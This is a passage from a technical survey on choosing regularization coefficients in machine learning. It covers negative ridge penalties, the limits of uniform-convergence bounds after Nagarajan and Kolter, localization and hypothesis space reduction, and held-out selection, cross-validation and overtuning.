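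(λ²‖θ*‖² + nσ²d)/(n + λ)².

The first part is the signal lost through shrinkage and the second is the noise that remains. The sum is lowest at

λ = σ²d/‖θ*‖².

If the total signal strength ‖θ*‖² is fixed, the best coefficient grows in proportion to the number of features, because the same signal is spread over more weights and each weight adds its own noise. For d = n = 1,000 and ‖θ*‖² = 10σ², the best λ is 100, which gives an error of 0.91σ², compared with σ² without a penalty. A λ of 1,000 raises the error to 2.75σ².

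*The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020) simulates random uncorrelated features and finds the same best λ at every sample size, including samples much smaller than d. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager) allows correlated features and lets d and n grow in proportion. The limiting risk then depends only on the spectrum, the signal strength and the ratio d/n. If the signal points in a random direction, the best λ is still σ²d/‖θ*‖², whatever the correlations, so a larger model needs a larger penalty.

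### A few strong directions and many weak ones

Real signals often do not point in a random direction. Kobak and colleagues used the activity of 3,116 genes in 64 rats to predict ten blood-chemistry values. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation showed a clear best λ above zero, and smaller values led to bad overfitting. With all the genes, the smallest λ they tried was the best for five of the ten outcomes. For four others the best λ was larger, but a λ near zero did almost as well. The penalty therefore brought little or no benefit for these nine outcomes. They tried only positive values on these data, so the result doesn't show whether a negative λ would have been better.

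Their simulation reproduces the effect. All features have a slight positive correlation and equal true weights, so the signal lies along the direction in which the inputs vary most. The sample size is again 64, and the signal has ten times the variance of the noise. Above about 600 features, the best λ was negative, and at 1,000 features it was −150. With uncorrelated features and the same n, d and signal-to-noise ratio, the best λ would have been 100, so no formula that depends on d alone can be right in both cases.

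Low-variance directions in the data already shrink the fit, as a ridge penalty does. When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and ridge regression converges to the one with the smallest norm as λ goes to zero. Kobak and colleagues prove that adding q random features with variance λ/q, and then taking the minimum-norm fit, is equivalent to a ridge penalty of λ as q grows. The formula for the minimum-norm fit contains XXᵀ, the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. The extra features add to XXᵀ a matrix that converges to λ times the identity, which is what a ridge penalty adds.

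In the simulation with 1,000 features, one direction has a variance of 101 and the other 999 have a variance of 1, so the weak directions act like an implicit ridge penalty of about 1,000. The strong direction on its own would need a penalty of only σ²/‖θ*‖², or about 10. An explicit λ of −150 removes part of the excess and slightly increases the share of the signal that the fit recovers, from about 87 percent to about 88. Removing much more would amplify the noise fitted in the weak directions.

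A negative λ rewards large weights rather than penalizing them, so with more features than examples, the ridge objective has no minimum. Researchers instead extend the closed formula for the ridge estimate to negative λ. This works as long as λ stays away from minus the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ, where the estimate grows without bound. Kobak and colleagues ran into this problem with handwritten digits, using 64 training images and 2,000 random features. The best λ was about −80 on average over the 80 of 100 training sets whose smallest eigenvalue was above 100. Over all 100 sets, the risk fell steadily only until λ reached about −35.

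*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) describes a related mechanism, in which noise in the features acts as an extra ridge term and can be enough to regularize the fit. But implicit shrinkage can be excessive. Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, add pure noise features of full variance and show that the estimated weights shrink towards zero, until the model predicts no better than one without features. The best λ stays positive here because the features are independent. When they instead add noise examples with an outcome of zero, the best λ can be negative even with a few independent features.

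### Conditions for a negative penalty

From 2020 onwards, theorists derived conditions under which these observations hold. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) analysed ridge regression with d and n in fixed proportion, and also found a zero or negative coefficient beneficial in certain two-layer neural networks. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) summarizes its condition for the best coefficient to be negative as a high signal-to-noise ratio and good alignment between the signal and the strong directions. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) constructs a classification problem in which the best coefficient is also negative.

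The most general conditions come from Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. They do not assume that the true relationship is linear, only that the data have enough finite moments. Their survey of old and new results leads to this picture:

| Situation | Best λ |
|---|---|
| More examples than features, new data like the training data | positive |
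| Uncorrelated features of equal variance, new data like the training data | positive |
| Signal in a random direction | positive |
| More features than examples, signal sufficiently aligned with the strong directions | negative |
| More features than examples, new inputs from another distribution | can be negative, even with uncorrelated training features of equal variance |
| New data with another relationship between inputs and outcomes | can be negative, even with more examples than features |

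Patil and colleagues also prove that when λ is chosen optimally, with negative values allowed, the risk changes monotonically with d/n, the ratio of features to examples. The well-known peak in the error when d is close to n therefore comes from a poorly tuned λ.

Kim and Oh study the opposite arrangement, where much of the signal lies in weak directions. Ridge regression multiplies the signal along a direction of variance μ by μ/(μ + κ), so a positive κ shrinks the signal most in weak directions, and a negative κ amplifies it most there. At κ = −0.05, the signal grows by 5 percent along a direction of variance 1 and doubles along one of variance 0.1. Kim and Oh show that a negative adjustment can reduce the error when the lost signal outweighs the added noise. They measure the adjustment from a positive baseline, so their advice often amounts to using a smaller positive penalty. This fits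 the first row of the table, since their range of negative values exists only if there are at least as many examples as features.

Zero is not a safe default either. In the spiked simulation with 75 features and data for 64 rats, the best λ was clearly positive, and the minimum-norm fit was at its worst near that size. The sign and size of the best coefficient depend on where the signal lies in the spectrum, which cannot be determined from either d or the norm of the weights.

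### Hypotheses that the method never returns

A uniform bound must also cover hypotheses that the method would never choose, which increases the coefficient. In Maurer and Pontil's simulation with 500 hypotheses, about 50 have a true risk below 0.30, and with 500 examples the method almost never picks any of the others. A bound for 50 independent hypotheses would need λ = 3.08 instead of 3.71. The reduction is modest because λ depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm.

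For continuous classes, the unreachable part can be far larger. Kobak and colleagues point out that gradient descent for least squares, started from zero, moves only along combinations of the training inputs. In the rat data, it therefore moves in only 64 of 3,116 dimensions. We cannot replace d with 64, however, because which 64 dimensions it moves in depends on the sample, and a valid bound must also cover what the method could return on other samples.

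*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, by Nagarajan and Kolter, takes this restriction as far as possible. It applies the bound only to the hypotheses that gradient descent returns on a set of typical samples, and shows that even this bound can be vacuous.

In their linear example, each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label y, and D noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D. The signal has length 2/√n. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the weights have a signal part, which points in the right direction, and a noise part, which is the sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by its input's label.

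On a new input, the signal part contributes 4 towards the correct label. The noise part contributes a random amount with standard deviation √(1,024n/D), because the new noise is nearly orthogonal to the training noise. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier mislabels about 4 in 100,000 new inputs. On a training input, the noise part contains that input's own noise vector and adds about 32, for a total of about 36.

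Suppose we reverse the noise in every training input but keep the signal and label the same. The contribution of 32 becomes −32, the total becomes about −28, and the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. But the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform bound may ignore a fraction δ of samples, but it must ignore the same samples for every hypothesis. If δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its reversal both remain among the typical samples. The classifier trained on that sample has a true risk ε near 0, but its empirical risk on the reversal is 1. Any two-sided bound must cover this gap, so it is at least 1 − ε.

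The dimension-free bound fails here as well. The learned weights have length 6√n and the inputs have length √32. With a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the output for the correct label rises from 0 to 36, the complexity term 2cBR/√n is about 1.9, which exceeds the maximum loss of 1. The term stays the same at every sample size because the length of the weights grows in proportion to √n. Training uses no penalty, so the bound is again loose without causing over-penalization.

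Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in trained networks. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until it classified 99 percent of the training data with a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), but two well-known norm-based bounds grew like n^0.68 because their norms increased with n. The bounds were better with larger batches. In a second experiment, they trained a two-layer network to separate two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell like n^(−0.5), but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. The moved sample again has the same distribution as the original.

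I think this result supports weaker conclusions about coefficients than the title suggests, for two reasons. First, the theorem concerns two-sided bounds, as Nagarajan and Kolter state, whereas a certificate only requires that true risk not exceed empirical risk by too much. In the restricted class every hypothesis has a true risk below ε, so β = ε and λ = 0 satisfy the one-sided requirement. But nobody could know this without first knowing the true risks, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no standard tool that is purely one-sided. They show that in their examples even PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually appear in one-sided form, are subject to the same limit. Second, the examples have no explicit penalty, and Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes regularization such as weight decay.

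### Replies and the debate in 2025 and 2026

In the linear example, deleting the noise part leaves a classifier with very few parameters, which makes nearly the same predictions and has a good uniform bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this bound explains the modified classifier and not the original. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn the idea into a general method. They choose a surrogate, a theoretical predictor close to the learned one, and split the gap between true and empirical risk into three parts:

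1. the true risk of the learned predictor minus that of the surrogate,
2. the true risk of the surrogate minus its empirical risk,
3. the empirical risk of the surrogate minus that of the learned predictor.

Uniform convergence has to control only the second part. The surrogate may fit the sample less well than the learned predictor, and the third part measures this difference.

Their main example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the minimum-norm fit reproduces the noisy outcomes exactly. They prove that if a class contains this fit in more than two thirds of samples, no two-sided uniform bound for the class can fall below 1.5σ², where σ² is the lowest possible risk. The true gap can be close to σ², and a uniform bound on the fit itself is then too large. As a surrogate they take the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the outcomes.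 The first part of the gap is then the risk added by fitting the noise, and a uniform bound shows that the second part vanishes. The third part is the surrogate's empirical risk on the actual outcomes, which is the average squared noise, about σ².

The argument works only if the spectrum is "benign", a condition from Bartlett and colleagues' work on this problem. There must be few strong directions compared with n, and so many weak ones that the noise is spread thinly over them, much as in the rat data. Negrea and colleagues first claimed the result for a slightly wider range of spectra, then narrowed the range after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. They treat an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's similarly, using a surrogate that discards a few bits of information about the training data.

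*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a study of fits that look wrong but predict well, cites another reply, proposed by Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro in 2021. They apply uniform convergence only to predictors that have bounded norm and fit the sample exactly, called interpolators. This avoids the problem in the linear example, where a classifier trained on one sample misclassifies the reversed sample. Because the classifier does not interpolate the reversed sample, a bound for that sample need not cover it. The class now depends on the data, unlike in the two-sided bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter rule out. The reply leaves open whether a network's norm is small enough for such a bound to be useful, and the experiments with growing norms suggest it may not be.

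In the second half of *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan switches to estimating the generalization gap from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls uniform-convergence bounds vacuous at practical scale, whether they rest on VC dimension, covering numbers, Rademacher complexity or norms. That is fair for bounds that treat every hypothesis in a class alike. But Finzi and colleagues' certificates for language models, which give short descriptions more weight, are well below the trivial limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* holds that the classical results are correct and explain why sample size must grow with capacity, but that worst-case bounds do not explain why large networks do well on natural data.

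Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, list negative results and positive signs and conclude that it "remains unclear" whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks. They add that even tight bounds would guarantee only that a method does about as well on new data as on its training data, not that it fits the training data well. A good fit requires a class that contains a good hypothesis, and the theory does not identify which small class contains one.

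## Smaller coefficients from a reduced class or from held-out data

One way to lower the coefficient is to discard the hypotheses that the method would never choose and derive the coefficient from the rest. Another is to try several coefficients and compare the resulting hypotheses on held-out examples.

### Localization

Suppose the true risk of a hypothesis is 0.3 above the lowest in the class. A loose bound on its gap is enough to show that the method won't choose it, because we only need to rule out sampling error large enough to cancel that difference. Only hypotheses nearly as good as h* need a tight bound, so localization measures complexity near h* instead of over the whole class. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, explain that the Rademacher complexity of a whole class cannot give a rate better than 1/√n, because it doesn't take into account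 that the method will probably choose from a small subset with low error.

The size of that subset depends on the excess risk, which is the quantity being bounded. This circularity is resolved by finding a fixed point. Let ψ(r) be, up to a constant, the Rademacher complexity of the hypotheses whose predictions differ from those of h* by at most r in mean square. It limits how far sampling error can distort the comparison between h* and any of these hypotheses. If a hypothesis at distance r also has an excess risk of about r, sampling error can make it look better than h* only where ψ(r) is at least r. As r shrinks, ψ(r) shrinks no faster than √r, so ψ(r) equals r at exactly one positive value, r*. Above r*, the true difference outweighs the sampling error, so the excess risk of empirical risk minimization is at most of order r*.

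For squared loss and linear predictors with d weights, ψ(r) is at most √(dr/n), so r* = d/n. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, r* is 0.01, while the complexity of the whole class is about 0.1. Applying ψ repeatedly also leads to r*. Starting from r = 1, the first step gives 0.1. If only hypotheses within 0.1 of h* still matter, their complexity is ψ(0.1), or 0.032, and the next two steps give 0.018 and 0.013. After six steps, the result is within 8 percent of r*. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this iteration converges equally fast for every ψ of this kind.

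The argument assumes that a hypothesis with small excess risk makes nearly the same predictions as h*, in the sense that its mean squared distance from h* is at most a constant B times its excess risk. The curvature of squared loss guarantees this over a bounded convex class. Without such a condition, localization may not help at all. The 1,000 fair coins from the earlier sections each have a true risk of 0.5, so all are equally good and no amount of data can rule any out. Without further assumptions, Bartlett and colleagues obtain only the familiar rate of about √(V ln n/n) for classifiers of finite VC dimension whose lowest risk is above zero.

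In classification, a condition on the noise can replace curvature. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies classifiers whose inputs an adversary may perturb, assumes that few inputs have a label probability close to one half. Specifically, the share of inputs whose label probability is within u of one half is at most a constant times u^α. The variance of the difference in loss between a classifier and the best one is then at most a constant times the excess risk raised to the power α/(1 + α). At α = 0 the condition imposes no restriction, and as α grows the relation approaches the linear one that curvature provides.

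The constants in these bounds are large. In the example with 100 weights, if all prediction errors are below 1, the theorem limits the excess risk to 705r* plus a small confidence term. This limit is more than 7 at 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1.4 million. Bartlett and colleagues attribute the 705 to a step in their proof that they could not apply to the original class, and say that the constant would otherwise have been 7. With a constant of 7, the limit at 10,000 examples would be about 0.07, still above 0.05.

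Koltchinskii observed in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* that penalties based on VC dimension are often much larger than the gap they should cover. He proposed computing the penalty over the finite pool of hypotheses that the search visits, so that the data determine the classes. His *2004 IMS Medallion Lecture* (2007) used fixed-point bounds to construct penalties for structural risk minimization. But Gilles Blanchard and Pascal Massart object in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* that such penalties always contain unknown constants, whose theoretical values either are far too pessimistic or depend on unknown features of the distribution.

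For data with heavy tails, localized Rademacher complexities can also be needlessly large. Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, replace them with the corresponding quantities for a Gaussian process with the same covariances. Their learning procedure requires the distances between hypotheses only up to a constant factor. For linear regression with d weights and noise variance σ², the Gaussian fixed point gives an excess risk of order σ²d/n once n exceeds a multiple of d. Localization therefore improves the rate from √(d/n) to d/n, but the bound still grows with d.

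### Yabe and Maehara's algorithm

These results bound the excess risk but do not supply a coefficient. Yabe and Maehara compute one from a reduced class, a method they call empirical hypothesis space reduction. Let α be the coefficient from a uniform bound on the full class:

1. Minimize L_n(h) + (α/√n) r(h) over the class, and record the minimum, v.
2. Among the hypotheses with L_n(h) ≤ v + 3(α/√n) r(h) + slack, find the largest value of the regularizer, u, or an upper bound on it.
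3. Keep every hypothesis with L_n(h) ≤ v + 3(α/√n) u + slack, and compute a new coefficient μ for this reduced class.
4. Minimize L_n(h) + (μ/√n) r(h).

The slack is 5β plus an allowance for any error in estimating the regularizer, for example when r(h) is the standard deviation of the loss. Step 2 makes the cut-off in step 3 the same for every hypothesis, so the reduced class is convex if the empirical risk and the original class are both convex. Convexity makes the reduced class's coefficient easier to compute.

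The best hypothesis survives on any sample where the full uniform bound holds. To see why, suppose the regularizer is known exactly, and let g be the minimizer from step 1. The bound at g gives L(g) ≤ v + β. Since h* has the lowest true risk, L(h*) ≤ v + β as well. The other side of the bound, applied to h*, then gives

L_n(h*) ≤ L(h*) + (α/√n) r(h*) + β ≤ v + (α/√n) r(h*) + 2β.

The cut-off allows three times this penalty plus 5β, so h* passes easily. It is this loose because μ must also cover the gap of the hypothesis that step 4 chooses.

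The reduced class depends on the sample, so a uniform bound for a fixed class doesn't apply to it directly. Yabe and Maehara solve this with a fixed intermediate class defined by the unknown true risks. When the bounds hold, this class contains both h* and the final choice, and the reduced class contains it. A larger class never has a smaller coefficient, so the reduced class's coefficient μ is large enough for the intermediate class, even though the intermediate class can't be computed.

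The first two bounds, for the full class and for the estimated regularizer, may each fail with probability δ/n, which leaves nearly all of δ for the final bound. The method works with any regularizer and any way of deriving uniform bounds. Unlike earlier localization methods, it builds the reduced class around a penalized solution instead of the plain empirical risk minimizer.

### The 500-hypothesis simulation again

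Yabe and Maehara tested the algorithm on Maurer and Pontil's simulation with δ = 0.5 and samples of 20 to 2,000 examples, and averaged the results over 1,000 random problems. They compared it with empirical risk minimization and with variance penalization whose coefficient was fixed at the theoretical value of 3.90.

Up to about 1,000 examples, both penalized methods had lower excess risk than empirical risk minimization. Beyond that, the fixed coefficient did worse than no penalty. The reduced coefficient, which began to fall near n = 300, did best up to about 1,500 examples and remained competitive with empirical risk minimization after that.

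The paper's formulas do not explain a gain of this size. At n = 300 the cut-off is about 0.74 above v, but the true risks span only 0.5, so no hypothesis should drop out. At n = 2,000 the cut-off is about 0.18 above v, so roughly 190 hypotheses should remain, which lowers the coefficient only from 3.90 to 3.64. That change seems too small to close the gap to empirical risk minimization, so the program probably used a lower cut-off than the published one. If a single hypothesis remained, the coefficient would be 1.67.

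The experiment therefore supports lowering the coefficient as data accumulate, but it is weaker evidence for the published constants. Its class is also a list of 500 independent hypotheses, so there is no dimension to vary.

### How much of the dimension disappears

For variance penalization over d parameters, Yabe and Maehara claim a leading error term that does not depend on the size of the class. They assume that the true risk has a unique minimum and rises around it at least as fast as a‖h − h*‖². For n above some minimum n₀, the excess risk is then at most

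√(8V* ln(cn/δ)/n) + a remainder of order √(ln n/n^(1+2/d)),

where V* is the variance of the loss of h*.

The reduced class lies in a ball around h* whose radius shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4). The proof covers this ball at a precision of about n^(−1/4−1/d). The radius divided by the precision is a constant times n^(1/d), so the number of hypotheses in the cover is that constant to the power d, times n. Its logarithm contains ln n only once, whereas the full class has d ln n. But the constant to the power d is still there, inside c:

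c = 2(4dc′/a)^(d/2).

Therefore ln c grows at least linearly with d, and in fact somewhat faster, because c′ comes from the covering number of the full class and is at least about 7√d. For d = 100 and a = 1, ln c is at least 513. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, ln(n/δ) is 17, so ln c makes up about 97 percent of ln(cn/δ), even though c is treated as a constant. With V* = 1/4, the leading term is at least 0.033, compared with 0.006 if c were 1. ln n would exceed ln c only if n had more than 220 digits.

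The remainder is smaller than √(ln n/n) only by the factor n^(−1/d). At d = 100 and a million examples, this factor is 0.87. For it to fall to one half, n would have to be 2^100, or about 10^30.

The minimum sample size n₀ also depends on the covering number of the full class. For a unit ball with 100 parameters and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, n₀ is at least about 210,000, even if the assumption about the shape of the risk holds as widely as the theorem allows. With 1,000 parameters, the cut-off in step 3 exceeds the largest possible loss until n reaches about one million, so step 3 discards no hypotheses before then. Any reduction in the coefficient on smaller samples comes from the coarser cover, not from discarding hypotheses.

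The claim of dimension independence is correct as n goes to infinity with d fixed. In the high-dimensional problems that motivated the algorithm, d is large compared with ln n, and the theorem guarantees much less.

### Choosing the coefficient on held-out examples

Held-out selection avoids the covering number altogether. The user sets aside m examples, trains one hypothesis on the rest for each of M candidate coefficients, and keeps the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the m held-out examples. Once training is over, there are only M hypotheses to compare, and none of them depends on the held-out data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply to a class of size M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every held-out average is within

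√(ln(2M/δ)/(2m))

of the true risk. For 20 candidates, 2,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, this two-sided margin is 0.041, whether the model has ten weights or a billion. With 200 candidates it is 0.047. For comparison, the covering bound for 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples gave a margin of 0.72.

The held-out average plus the margin is a valid upper bound on the chosen hypothesis's true risk. That risk is also guaranteed to exceed the best candidate's by no more than two margins, or 0.082. This second guarantee compares the candidates only with one another, so if all 20 coefficients are ten times too large, the chosen one will be too.

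Neighbouring coefficients often produce similar hypotheses, which makes comparing them more accurate. If each candidate disagrees with the best one on at most 4 percent of examples, the difference between their losses has a variance of at most 0.04. Bennett's inequality then bounds the extra risk from selection at about 0.017.

Blanchard and Massart show that held-out selection benefits from favourable noise conditions without the user having to know them, whereas a localized penalty must include the noise condition in its formula. Their proof takes about a page and uses only a union bound and Bernstein's inequality, a close relative of Bennett's. Under the noise condition in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, selection adds error of order (ln(M/δ)/m)^((1+α)/(2+α)). Leaving out constants, M = 20 candidates, m = 2,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05 give 0.055 at α =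 0, 0.021 at α = 1 and about 0.003 for very large α.

For regression with squared loss, the fast rate requires no special noise condition. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) considers M fixed functions with values between 0 and 1, and outcomes with light-tailed noise. The expected error of the selected function is at most twice the lowest error among the candidates, plus a constant times (σ² + 1) ln(eM)/m. Because of the factor of two, the selected function may not match the best candidate when all of them are poor.

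The theory could not show that penalties do better than hold-out. Blanchard and Massart wrote in 2006 that "hold-out is our nemesis for theory" and that cross-validation is the nemesis in practice.

### The cost of a smaller training set

The first objection to held-out selection is that it takes examples away from training. If the excess risk is of order σ²d/n, setting aside 2,000 of 10,000 examples raises it by 25 percent, and setting aside half doubles it. Blanchard and Massart accept this objection in principle but point out that the constants in penalty theory are so large that they hide any advantage from using the full sample.

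The user can recover the lost data by retraining on all 10,000 examples with the chosen coefficient, but which scaling of the coefficient to keep fixed depends on the method. For the lasso, it is λ in the √n convention. For ridge regression with a fixed total signal, it is the coefficient in the unnormalized objective, since its best value does not depend on n. The held-out certificate does not cover the retrained hypothesis.

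Cross-validation also uses every example for training, and each one serves as a test case once. In the least-squares calculation of the earlier sections, with V folds, each fit uses a share (V − 1)/V of the data, which raises the error from noise to σ²D/n times V/(V − 1). On average, the cross-validation score therefore equals the training error on the full sample plus a penalty of

(σ²D/n)(1 + V/(V − 1)).

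Mallows' penalty is 2σ²D/n. Five-fold cross-validation penalizes 12.5 percent more than this, and ten-fold penalizes 5.6 percent more. Five-fold cross-validation is therefore close to the factor of 1.12 that did best in Arlot's simulation.

A split can also supply the penalty itself. For density estimation, *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation* analyses a penalty computed by comparing the fits on two parts of the sample. If one part holds a share τ of the data, the mean of the penalty is 2x((1 − τ)/τ)D/n, where D measures the model's complexity and x is a factor the user sets. At x = τ/(1 − τ), the mean equals the expected optimism, 2D/n, for every split. The user therefore does not need to know D to obtain a penalty that grows with complexity.

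Cross-validation penalizes slightly too much on average, but Lei reports that it often selects models with slightly too little regularization. Both can be true because selection depends on random scores, and a somewhat too flexible model can score best by chance. One common correction picks the simplest model whose score is within one standard deviation of the best. Lei describes a more formal version, which builds a set of models that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one and picks the simplest. In problems such as choosing features for linear regression, this can identify the correct model consistently where ordinary cross-validation fails. Another solution is to train on a vanishing fraction of the data and evaluate on the rest, which makes the comparison more accurate but leaves little data for fitting.

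The stability-based theory of risk estimation needs no measure of class size. Lei traces it to work by Bousquet and André Elisseeff in 2002. Later central limit theorems also give confidence intervals for the risk of stable methods.

A different split of the data might favour a different coefficient. *Aggregated Hold-Out* (2019) therefore repeats the selection on several splits and averages the chosen predictors, or takes a majority vote in classification. In its experiments, this did much better than a single split and, with well-chosen settings, better than cross-validation. For one type of regression, it did better than even the best possible choice of a single coefficient. The paper also proves guarantees for some unbounded losses, whereas most earlier theory of held-out selection required bounded ones.

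### Repeated use of the held-out data

The margin of 0.041 holds if the user fixes the list of candidates, or at least the rule that generates them, before looking at the held-out scores. Users often look at the scores and then decide what to try next. Suppose the user learns only whether each new candidate beat the previous best. The number of possible next candidates at most doubles with each attempt, so there can be about a million possible candidates over 20 attempts. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 0.066. If the user sees exact scores, the union bound has to cover many more candidates.

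In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) define overtuning as a search ending with a setting that has higher test error than one it had earlier ranked first. To measure the effect in practice, they reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, all with random search or a fixed grid, and compared this increase in test error with the largest improvement the search had found.

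About 60 percent of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70 percent lost less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10 percent, the final setting was worse than the first one tried. These figures leave out the 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning barely improved the test error, because the fraction lost is unreliable there. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two others showed it in more than half of the runs.

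The problem is worst with small data sets, where validation scores are noisy. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments on 118 data sets in which drawing a new split for each candidate improved the result, but setting aside an extra sample for the final choice made it worse. In another comparison, on 64 data sets, validation scores overstated performance less with ten-fold cross-validation than with a single split. They also cite a large study of Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting despite repeated use of the same test data.

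Repeated use is a more serious problem for certificates than for selection, since optimism shared by all candidates does not change their ranking.

### Held-out examples that are not independent

Held-out data are a fair test only if they resemble new cases. Suppose every student appears twice in the birthday records, and the lecturer holds out a random fifth of the entries. About 80 percent of the held-out entries then have a copy in the training set. A rule that memorizes the training set gets all of these right and guesses the rest, so its error is about 0.1 on the held-out entries but 0.5 on new students. The lecturer would choose far too small a coefficient, even with a larger held-out sample.

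Time series have a milder form of the same problem, because neighbouring observations are similar. Holding out whole blocks or only the latest observations can reduce the overlap, but Hoeffding's margin still does not apply. Lei restricts his theory to independent examples from one distribution and points to other methods for time series, spatial data and networks.

Holding out data can also fail when the observations are independent but have different distributions. Blanchard and Massart give the example of regression at fixed inputs, where the held-out inputs may be unlike the training inputs, so a low error on one part need not mean a low error on the other. They regard this as a strong reason to keep studying penalties, since a penalty such as Mallows' uses all the inputs without a split.

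### Tuning a continuous or many-dimensional coefficient

When the coefficient is chosen from a finite grid of M values, the error that selection can add depends on ln M. If the coefficient can take any value, there are infinitely many candidates, and this error can again depend on the model's dimension d. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (Balcan, Goyal and Sharma, 2025) studies this problem for a user who has T related regression tasks and wants one setting that will work on future tasks. For the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, the best earlier bound on the loss from imperfect tuning was of order √(d/T), which cannot be improved for worst-case distributions.

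For well-behaved distributions, Balcan and colleagues obtain a bound that does not grow with d. If the inputs have light tails and each task has n training examples, the loss from imperfect tuning is of order 1/√(nT) + √(ln(1/δ)/T), up to logarithmic factors. The result requires n to be at least of order d, which excludes the case with more features than examples, and it requires the ridge coefficient to stay above a fixed positive value. A user who chooses among 20 fixed settings and has a bounded loss could avoid both conditions, because the union bound applies with tasks in place of examples.

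Some methods tune many regularization parameters at once. *Cross-regularization* (Brito, 2025) updates a model's weights by gradient steps on the training data and its regularization parameters by gradient steps on held-out data. For ridge regression, the training data determine the direction of the weight vector and the held-out data determine its length. On synthetic data, a single training run matched the best ridge coefficient, and a similar method matched the best lasso on a medical data set.

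Brito's bound on the squared error in estimating k regularization parameters from m held-out examples is of order k ln(1/δ)/m. It doesn't depend on the number of model weights, but it assumes that the held-out loss is strongly curved in the regularization parameters, which may not be true for neural networks. The bound also grows with the number of regularization parameters. In a ten-layer network with 1,000 units per layer, using one noise level per layer gives ten parameters, so k/m = 0.005 with 2,000 held-out examples. Using one noise level per unit gives 10,000 parameters and k/m = 5, so the parameters can overfit the held-out data too.
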